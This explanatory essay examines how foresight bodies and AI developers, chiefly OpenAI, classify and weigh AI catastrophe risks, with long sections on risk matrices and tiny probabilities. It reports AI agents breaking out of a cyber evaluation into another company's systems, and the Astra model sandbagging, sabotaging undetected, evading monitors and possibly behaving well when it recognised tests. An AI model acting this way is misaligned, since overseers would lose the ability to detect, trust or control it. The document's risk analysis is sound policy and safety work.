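For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, asked roughly 500 officials, foresight experts and others to assess 35 possible disruptions. They scored the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5 and estimated when it could occur.

"Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth when the centre combined likelihood and impact. It ranked tenth for likelihood and outside the top ten for impact. Respondents thought it could happen in about six years. Its average scores, shown only on a chart, were above 2 on both scales.

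The centre defines this item as a situation in which AI develops rapidly, its use becomes pervasive, and society cannot keep up or understand where people are using it. The likely effects it discusses include biased decisions, invasions of privacy, manipulation and high energy use, along with AI that exploits weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Respondents who gave the item a high likelihood may have been thinking of developments already under way in 2024. Despite its name, the item does not describe loss of control, so the ratings don't measure the chance that people will be unable to shut down an AI system.

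The Canadian scores are also harder to use than the UK register's, which stand for ranges of probability. Policy Horizons Canada says only that its scale runs from low to high. Two respondents could both choose 3 when one meant 10% and the other 50%.

The results show how a combined ranking can obscure an extreme event. A world war had the highest impact of all 35 disruptions but was missing from the combined top ten. The centre responded by placing it on a separate list of eight "underanticipated" disruptions, explaining that people sometimes judge high-impact events improbable because they are hard to imagine. Readers can compare this list with the survey rankings to see where the centre's analysts disagreed with the respondents. None of the eight concerns AI, and not all are improbable, since respondents ranked one of them, the widespread sale of biological data, as the fourth most likely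 disruption.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The first reason to leave probabilities out is that the evidence for them is weak. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from uncertainty, which it says people cannot resolve by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. It adds in its 2023 paper that quantitative forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress and may draw on too narrow a range of expertise. If the office had printed "3%" beside the Take-Off scenario, the figure would have had the same false precision as a doubtful score in the risk register, and a busy department might have skipped the scenario.

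The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that features of advanced AI such as rapid feedback loops limit the value of historical analogies. These features are a reason to distrust precise forecasts, but the centre finds that they also complicate scenario planning, even when it leaves out numbers.

The UK scenarios are also poorly suited to probabilities because they overlap. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of several, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI, which the office called implausible. Taken literally, each complete scenario is almost certain not to happen, and knowing its probability would help a planner very little.

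Critics can reply that readers will assign their own probabilities. The health department came close to this when it treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption, which excluded the two scenarios in which progress slows. The Government Office for Science also hints at probabilities by describing AI progress as having slowed, continued or taken off relative to current trends. Many readers will take "continued" as the main forecast and Take-Off as an outlier.

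Other readers may treat all the scenarios as equally likely. Their estimates would then depend on how the office divided up the future. Take-Off has a 20% chance if the five scenarios are equally likely, but 33% if the three trajectories are, because slow and continued progress have two scenarios each. In the 2023 set, two of the five scenarios had the top score for capability, so the same method would have given that level of capability a 40% chance. A reader who used this method again in 2026 would have halved the estimate to 20%, although the office had merged the two scenarios because they overlapped, not because it thought them less likely.

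Using words instead of numbers for probabilities can mislead readers, because people may mean different probabilities by similar phrases. British intelligence analysts do not use "highly unlikely" for chances as low as 1%, but the experts who used similar language about existential risk in 2023 may have meant a chance that low.

If a measure would help in all five scenarios, such as keeping staff who can run a hospital without AI, officials can justify it without deciding which future is most likely. Probabilities matter when a measure helps in only one. Suppose a plan costs £50 million and would prevent £5 billion of damage in a future like Take-Off, but would be useless in the others. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of that future is above 1%. Officials therefore need to know whether experts put the chance above or below 1%, and a rough range may be enough.

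Foresight teams could leave the scenarios without probabilities and estimate the chances of specific events within them. Experts cannot sensibly say how likely the whole Take-Off scenario is, but they can estimate the chance that, by the end of 2030, an AI system running part of the electricity network resists shutdown for more than a day. The Government Office for Science considers quantitative forecasting stronger when analysts combine it with qualitative insight, as this approach would.

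*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, using probability to build the scenarios themselves, in this case for plans to reach net-zero emissions. An AI model simulates a panel of experts who agree on how different factors affect one another. A probabilistic method then generates consistent futures and subjects them to random shocks, so surprises are part of the main analysis instead of a separate exercise. For AI catastrophe, the method would have an obvious weakness, because an AI model would supply the judgements about how dangerous AI might become.

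## How do AI companies' safety frameworks decide which risks to track?

Before releasing a new model, an AI company has to decide which dangers to test for. The largest developers set out their choices in safety frameworks, which list the capabilities the company will measure, the level at which each becomes dangerous, and what the company will do when a model reaches that level. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests new models for the risks in its Tracked Categories but only studies those in its Research Categories. Its most common stated reason for putting a risk on the research list is that nobody can yet measure it well enough, and none of its stated reasons is that the risk is improbable.

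### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the company's policy, has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
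- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could produce the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

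OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if somebody can describe how the harm would come about. This is looser than the everyday meaning, in which a plausible event has a reasonable chance of happening. OpenAI sets no minimum probability or time period, so a pathway with a 1 in 10,000 chance qualifies just as one with a 1 in 10 chance does. This test is less strict about rare events than the UK register's reasonable worst-case rule.

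Likelihood can still affect the decision informally. Before applying the tests, OpenAI makes what it calls a holistic assessment of whether a capability presents a "real risk" of severe harm, and staff who think an event is very unlikely may decide that the risk is not real. The company also considers how likely severe harm is when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but it does this after choosing which capabilities to track.

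The measurability test excludes more risks than the plausibility test does. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto rented computers, earns money to pay for them and resists shutdown. An analyst can describe how this could lead to thousands of deaths, nobody could have done it with the tools of 2021, and the harm might be irreversible if engineers could not find every copy. But a good evaluation would have to show how long the copies could survive while people hunted for them, and that hunt is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Hacking is easier to test, because evaluators can give a model a vulnerable program and see whether it breaks in. A company that applied the five tests strictly could therefore track a hacking risk with a 0.1% chance of severe harm but leave a self-copying risk on the research list even if its chance of severe harm were 5%.

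The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable could exclude gradual loss of control. Its effects would not be immediate, so it would qualify only if people could not reverse them.

### Why autonomy moved to the research list

The previous version of the framework had a category called Model Autonomy. In version 2, OpenAI split it into three parts and kept only self-improvement as a Tracked Category. The other two became Research Categories:

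- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyber attack, without human direction
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources while committing crimes that add up to severe harm

OpenAI explained that self-improvement posed a distinct risk of a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to follow, and that it measured self-improvement with different evaluations. It said the threat models for the other two (accounts of how they would lead to harm) were "not yet sufficiently mature", but did not say that either was unlikely.

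Two more Research Categories concern how a model behaves towards the people testing it. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in an evaluation, and undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and sabotaging safety code. OpenAI says some Research Categories do not cause harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. The fifth category, nuclear and radiological weapons, is there largely because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI also mentions physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, which make an attack less likely. It is therefore partly right to see the nuclear category as a remote possibility, but sandbagging's place on the same list is no evidence that it is unlikely.

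OpenAI sets no capability thresholds for the risks on its research list. It commits to improving its threat models and evaluations, reviewing each category periodically and publishing summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, receives the reviews and can recommend changes. For autonomous replication, OpenAI's suggested response is to make it a Tracked Category, but the framework does not include a reclassification trigger, meaning a specific result that would prompt the move.

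Research Categories can still affect a release. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it may assume that the model is more capable than its scores indicate. Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards can lead to stricter requirements, but only for models that have reached a dangerous level in a Tracked Category. A highly autonomous model that stayed below that level in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement would not face these stricter requirements.

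OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication also leaves out harm that depends on capabilities it already tracks. If a system spread by hacking into other computers, for example, the company would deal with it under cybersecurity. This avoids counting one danger twice, but it removes some of the clearest routes to catastrophe from the replication category, and the threat model for what remains is harder to develop.

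OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, since the old version had only one sentence on misalignment. But it called the standard for safeguards "super vague", because a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk could apply to any model, however dangerous. This vagueness particularly affects autonomy, which has no threshold of its own, so the release of an autonomous model depends largely on how strictly OpenAI interprets such phrases.

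OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which reserve the framework for severe harms, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It continued to address them by setting usage rules and investigating misuse.

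### How the law changed the lists

A company can change its own criteria, but it has less freedom when a law or an official code specifies the risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A developer that follows the code cannot omit loss of control on the grounds that evaluations for it are immature. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

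In May 2026, OpenAI responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both sets of requirements. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, according to its announcement (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares how the two documents classify the same dangers.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
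|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers, under CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Under CBRN, with threat models still in development |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Under loss of control |
| Autonomy, deception and evasion of control | Research | Under loss of control, with exploratory tiers |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | A category of its own, still exploratory |

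The legal framework also covers much smaller disasters. It includes incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI system that shut down a city's hospitals and caused 200 deaths could fall under the legal framework but not the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defends its higher threshold as a way to ensure that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, which is also the main argument for handling low-probability developments separately.

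Loss of control has three tiers. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow tests with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model roughly equals an expert on long projects and can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and its overseers can no longer reliably detect or rule out attempts to escape their control.

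OpenAI says that the tiers "remain exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement, and may change substantially. Autonomy and deception are now in the same document as cyber attacks, but much of the earlier division remains because OpenAI is still less confident about how to measure them. Tier 3 is also inherently hard to assess, because a model that is good at hiding its behaviour may produce the same reassuring test results as a safe one.

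The legal framework includes probability in the assessment. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. But its published tiers describe what a model can do and give no figure for how likely harm is at each tier, so a government official could not use them to place loss of control on the UK's likelihood scale.

Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for cyber attacks and for biological and chemical weapons almost word for word, so the law changed little about how OpenAI sorts these risks. It had more effect on the risks that OpenAI had removed or moved to the research list. OpenAI added manipulation back about a year after dropping it, though it still prefers to monitor manipulation after release instead of testing for it beforehand.

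### What happened when a model reached the Critical level

OpenAI's Tracked Categories have two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

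Version 2 did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. In all three categories, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified them. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Putting off the details made some sense in April 2025, when OpenAI had no Critical models and might have specified the wrong safeguards. The risk was that it would have to write the standard in a hurry while a valuable model was on hold.

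On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had some warning. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. AI agents running one of its cyber evaluations then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in that incident.

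OpenAI tightened security and paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise described a slowdown in development. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra training and evaluations had met the new requirements and could continue, but a significant number remained paused.

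OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave engineers time to secure the training systems, so it was not simply a response to the Critical threshold. The same post announced that Astra did meet that threshold. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier, and it released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

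Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied only from the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI can argue that by then it had specified and tested suitable safeguards and had no reason to halt. If it applied from 7 August, OpenAI may have broken it, because work on Astra continued while engineers were still defining and installing some of the controls. The Frontier Governance Framework supports the earlier date, because OpenAI says there that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

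OpenAI could reply that a complete halt would have been counterproductive, since it needed to run Astra to test its safeguards. It gave safety and alignment work priority when moving to the new, more secure systems. The need for testing is a good argument for exempting safety work, but version 2 contains no such exemption, and OpenAI let other work continue too. The company decided separately whether each activity could continue instead of halting them all. That may have been safe, but it was more permissive than the instruction to halt.

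On 18 August OpenAI said it would revise its safety framework, and two weeks later it designated Astra as Critical without having announced a new version. Its posts describe the safeguards for Astra in some detail, including isolated computing environments, encryption and monitoring, but they don't give a general standard that an outsider could apply to the next Critical model.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported the Financial Times' claim that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Changes to the team would not alter this formal process, but they could affect the quality of the advice.

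### How measurement shaped Astra's ratings

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, rated it Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. The evidence behind these ratings shows that even measurable categories still require a lot of judgement.

In one cybersecurity test, Astra worked for 29 hours and found a way to run its own code outside a web browser's protective sandbox. Experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some standard protections. They asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 harder challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful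 attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. The Critical definition refers to "many hardened" systems, so OpenAI had to decide how many systems that meant and how hardened they had to be. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* accepted the Critical rating, though it criticises much of the report.

The biology rating depended partly on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. On the test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When evaluators counted refusals as correct answers, cautiously assuming that the model could have answered correctly, the score rose to 90%, which put Astra above the warning level on three of the four tests instead of two. As a precaution,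 OpenAI treated Astra as High, although it thought that two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative.

The reasoning is harder to follow for self-improvement, the category most relevant to rapid loss of control. Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, which the company said was below its warning level for High. According to commentary on the system card, the section did not explain where the threshold was or how to interpret the results. Even when a category meets the requirement of being measurable, outsiders can still be unable to judge how close a model is to the limit.

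Evidence that Astra could evade monitoring did not lead OpenAI to add a fourth rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations and sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected. These abilities correspond to two Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, and resemble part of the description of Tier 2 loss of control. Astra did better in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards.

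According to the commentary on the system card, the fall to zero may not be good news, because Astra may have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. OpenAI warned in a later revision that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. This uncertainty supports OpenAI's view that it cannot yet measure these behaviours as well as it measures hacking, but it is not a reason to treat them as unlikely, because agents had already broken out of a test and into another company's systems.

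An actual failure and a rating in a tracked category led OpenAI to act on these risks without moving them from the research list to its Tracked Categories. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs. Afterwards it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and from 7 August to all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that the monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

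### Other ways to decide

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies less on measurement than OpenAI does. OpenAI's framework puts a plausible risk that nobody can measure on the research list. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a safety argument once the risk from misalignment is plausible, so the company has to use whatever evidence it has to explain why even a risk that nobody can measure is acceptable. For a self-copying AI system, Anthropic would have to make an argument about the system's abilities, its behaviour and the barriers to its escape, even if no single evaluation measured the danger.

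The weakness of this approach is that a company can write a persuasive argument from poor evidence, so outside scrutiny matters more. METR, an independent evaluation group, has reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is low. It also matters who decides when a risk has become plausible, because a company that sets a high threshold can postpone making its argument.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added lower capability levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI had done the opposite in 2025, removing its "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions. A lower level can give a company more time to prepare, but only if the company acts when a model reaches it. OpenAI's High threshold gave about six months' notice in cybersecurity, and the company still had not specified its Critical safeguards when Astra's results arrived. Version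 2 of OpenAI's framework is better designed for self-improvement, under which OpenAI should have made significant progress on Critical-level protections by the time a model reaches High.

OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that goal aspirational and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. If OpenAI makes such documentation compulsory, it could have to justify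 the safety of a training run even when the main concern is a capability on the research list.

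## Does the arithmetic of risk favour a separate list?

The UK government and OpenAI both put some AI risks on a separate list because those risks are hard to score in the same way as others. If they knew the probability and size of every harm, they could rank all risks by expected loss on one list. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths and a 50% chance of 2,000 deaths both have an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, so they would rank equally, and low probability alone would not justify a separate list.

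A minister could not decide what to buy from a ranking by expected loss alone. Suppose loss of control has an expected loss of £100 million and flooding has one of £20 million. Nobody has a workable plan for loss of control, but a £1 million barrier would halve the flood damage. The barrier would save £10 million on average, so the minister should buy it first. She can make this comparison only if both estimates use the same units.

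### What a five-point scale hides

Officials often use a risk matrix, a grid that converts ratings for likelihood and severity into priorities. On a scale like the UK's, a catastrophe that kills a billion people gets the same top impact score as an accident that kills 2,000. Suppose the accident has a 10% chance and the catastrophe 0.1%. The accident's expected loss is 200 deaths and the catastrophe's is a million, 5,000 times as many. But the accident scores 4 for likelihood and the catastrophe scores 1, so the accident looks more urgent.

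In the best-known critique of these grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) pointed out that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. According to Talbot's summary, Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression.

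A risk matrix can do worse than chance when probability falls as impact rises, according to the blog Eight to Late (2009). Floods follow this pattern, since small ones are common and huge ones are rare. A two-by-two grid is enough to show the problem. Probability and harm each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "high".

| Risk | Probability | Harm | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
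| A | 0.65 (high) | 0.10 (low) | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | Low | 0.14 |
| C | 0.10 (low) | 0.65 (high) | Medium | 0.065 |

B has more than twice the expected loss of A or C but gets the lowest rating. Ranking the three risks at random would sometimes put B first, which the grid never does. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined the problem using a case of tainted blood, accept that a matrix can still help promote discussion and tell high risks from low ones.

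These faults are a reason to improve the scale, which officials can do without a second list. Each band of deaths on the UK scale is about five times as high as the one below. Continuing that pattern to a billion deaths would take 13 rows instead of five. A separate list of catastrophes would also stop a billion deaths from getting the same rating as 2,000, but planners would then have to work out how the two lists compared.

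### How small probabilities combine

Suppose a government leaves twenty developments out of its main forecast because each has only a 2% chance of happening within five years. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, even though the government is right that each is unlikely. If they are not independent, the chance could be as low as 2%, if the developments always happened together, or as high as 40%, if no two could both happen.

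Keeping the twenty developments on one separate list makes this sum easier to do, which modestly favours separation. But someone still has to do it, and a reader who goes through the entries one at a time sees "2%" twenty times and may never think about the total.

Small probabilities also build up over time. A constant 1% risk every two years comes to about 4.9% over ten, the relevant figure for a company building a data centre to last that long. If AI systems are becoming more capable, the risk may not stay constant. A risk that began at 1% and doubled every two years would come to about 28% over the decade.

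Loss of control may also depend on something in the main forecast. Suppose it has a 20% chance if companies automate AI research and a 0.5% chance if they do not. These are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another has or has not happened. To get the overall figure, an analyst weights each by the chance of its condition:

- If automation has a 10% chance: 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 2.45%
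- If automation has a 60% chance: 0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 0.5% = 12.2%

The total rises fivefold even though nobody has learned anything new about whether AI systems resist control. If one team updates the automation forecast every quarter and another reviews the list of unlikely risks every two years, the list could still show 2.45% long after that figure was out of date. The second team could avoid this by recording the two conditional probabilities and recalculating the total whenever the forecast changed.

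A shared cause also makes unlikely developments arrive together. Suppose automation has a 10% chance of happening, and each of the government's twenty developments has a 15.5% chance with automation and a 0.5% chance without it. Each still has a 2% chance overall. If nothing else connects them, the chance that at least one happens falls from 33% to about 18%. But if automation happens, the government should expect about three of them at once, and a plan that assumes one emergency at a time would fail.

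### Arguments for treating extreme risks separately

The most technical argument for separation concerns heavy-tailed losses, where the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI accident that kills more than 1,000 people, and that each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an accident ten times less likely. Accidents that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people then contribute about 230 expected deaths, and so does each further tenfold range. Counting accidents that kill up to a billion people gives about 1,380 expected deaths, and stopping at 10,000 would miss five-sixths of them. With a thinner tail, in which each tenfold increase made an accident a hundred times less likely, stopping at 10,000 would miss only a tenth of the expected deaths.

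The economist Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that experience can never establish how likely the most extreme outcomes are, because they are too rare. He averaged 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled and got roughly a 5% chance of more than 7°C. In his model, people would give up an unlimited amount today for one extra unit of consumption in the future, unless the analyst assumed a limit on how bad a catastrophe could be. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. With a limit, the results depend heavily on where it is set, and nobody has good evidence for that. In one of his numerical examples, avoiding a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe would be worth about 83% of consumption.

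Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible nightmares, although he felt in 2009 that none was nearly as critical as climate change. His dismal theorem seems to suit AI, since nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control and no obvious mechanism would stop one at 10,000 deaths. But Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, says the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. And if officials count only deaths, the expected loss cannot exceed the world's population, so it cannot be infinite.

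Even if the theorem holds, it does not lead to a separate list. Weitzman objected to analysts discarding the tail. He wanted them to include it in the main cost-benefit analysis by simulating the worst scenarios far more often than their probability would suggest, though he allowed that each of the other nightmare scenarios might deserve its own analysis. This supports a special method for extreme cases, provided that analysts still compare the results with ordinary risks.

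Irreversibility is a simpler reason for special treatment. A town can rebuild after a flood, but if an AI system permanently escaped human control, people could not try again. That reason is hard to dispute for the worst scenarios, but precautions can be irreversible too. Weitzman observes that the buildup of greenhouse gases may prove permanent and hugely expensive, but that massive investment in clean technology may also prove partly unnecessary. A country that delayed useful medical AI for ten years could not bring back the patients it might have saved. Irreversibility also affects how bad a harm is, so officials can include it in the impact estimate, for example by giving one total loss more weight than a hundred losses of 1%.

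Separation might also protect research that gives early warning. Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would cost £5 billion unless they spent £200 million to prevent it. Prevention would save £100 million on average, which is less than it costs, so they reject it. Now suppose a study could establish for certain whether the danger is real. If it is, they will spend £200 million to avoid a £5 billion loss, a net gain of £4.8 billion. Since there is a 2% chance of that result, the study is worth up to £96 million, even though prevention is not worth funding without it. A study that detected a real danger 80% of the time, and gave a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none, would still be worth about £57 million.

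Ranking by expected loss alone can miss this value, but a danger need not be improbable for a study of it to be valuable. If the danger had a 50% chance of being real, the perfect study would be worth £100 million, because half the time it would save officials from paying for prevention they did not need. The study would be worth most, £192 million, at a probability of 4%, where the expected loss equals the cost of prevention. A research budget should therefore go to questions whose answers could change a decision, and some of those will concern likely risks. The argument also assumes that the answer arrives in time. Weitzman warned that the climate responds to emissions over centuries, so people may learn how bad the damage is only after they have committed themselves to it. An expensive study of an AI model could be almost worthless if the model recognises the test and behaves well for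 that reason.

The last argument is that extreme cases may need different remedies. Weitzman called for well-funded research into geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, as an emergency measure in case warming began to run out of control. He accepted that it might be unsuitable as a first line of defence. Responding to a loss of control over AI would likewise require finding and isolating copies of the system, which is a good reason to give that response plan its own specialists. But it doesn't show that officials should estimate or fund the risk separately.

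Splitting the budget can prevent worthwhile spending. Suppose better security at AI laboratories would cost £60 million and would reduce the expected losses from theft and from loss of control by £40 million each. An official responsible for only one of these risks would reject it, even though counting both risks shows an average net gain of £20 million.

### When tiny probabilities dominate

Ranking everything by expected loss has its own danger, since a large enough imagined harm can outweigh any probability, however small. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger offers to use magic to give the philosopher Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days and the loss is only one, so he hands over the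 wallet. A department could similarly move its favourite scenario to the top of a risk register by inflating the death toll.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The difficulty is deciding where to stop. The philosopher Petra Kosonen, in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, reports three suggested thresholds:

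- Buffon, in the eighteenth century, chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day.
- Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason.
- Monton chose 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks that reasonable people can differ.

Whether a risk falls below a fixed threshold also depends on how finely people divide up the future. Kosonen's example is an existential catastrophe during one hour in January 2055. A 10% risk over a century, spread evenly, is only about 1 in 9 million for any given hour, which Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore. If they ignored every hour, they would ignore the whole 10%. An official could make the same mistake by splitting loss of control into many detailed scenarios, each too improbable for the register.

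Another odd consequence of treating a small probability as zero is that people who do so will refuse any bet on that possibility, as Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory*. A planner who set the probability of loss of control to zero would have no reason to accept even a very cheap precaution. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* nevertheless argues that people sometimes have good reasons to round very small probabilities down to zero, because their evidence is too coarse to determine such numbers. Weitzman, by contrast, thought the same ignorance made it wrong to replace a small, imprecise probability with a precise zero.

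Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) accepts the conclusion that Monton wants to avoid. It defines fanaticism as the view that, for any tiny probability and any modest benefit, some prize is so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the certain benefit. One argument for this view starts with the certainty of saving one life. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better, and so does each further step of the same kind. If every step is an improvement, a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit is eventually better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must hold that, at some step, no benefit, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in probability.

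Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, conclude that everyone must choose among three uncomfortable positions. People can be reckless and follow the chain to its end, be timid and stop partway, or deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a middle view, which allows reasonable people a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most sweeping forms of recklessness and timidity.

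Governments do not have to settle this dispute before deciding whether to list AI catastrophe. The lowest published estimate given earlier, 0.01% by 2030, equals Buffon's threshold and is 200 billion times Monton's. Kosonen cites an estimate of 1 in 10 for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years. These estimates may be wrong, but they would have to be billions of times too high to resemble the odds in the mugger's offer.

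The mugger poses no problem if officials count only people now alive. A one in 10 quadrillion chance of killing all eight billion has an expected loss of less than a millionth of a death, while a 0.01% chance of killing 800 million has an expected loss of 80,000. The problem returns when officials count future generations, because the possible loss becomes much larger. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a new mugger asks for a pint of beer on the grounds that everyday actions have an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future.

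The future may be worth less in these calculations than it first appears. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of existential risk makes reducing it less valuable, since people who survive one danger may soon face another. If the risk were 1 in 6 every century, a civilisation that survived this century could expect only about five more centuries. At 1% a century, it could expect about 99. A government that believed the danger would pass after a few decades would have less reason to lower its estimate of the future's value.

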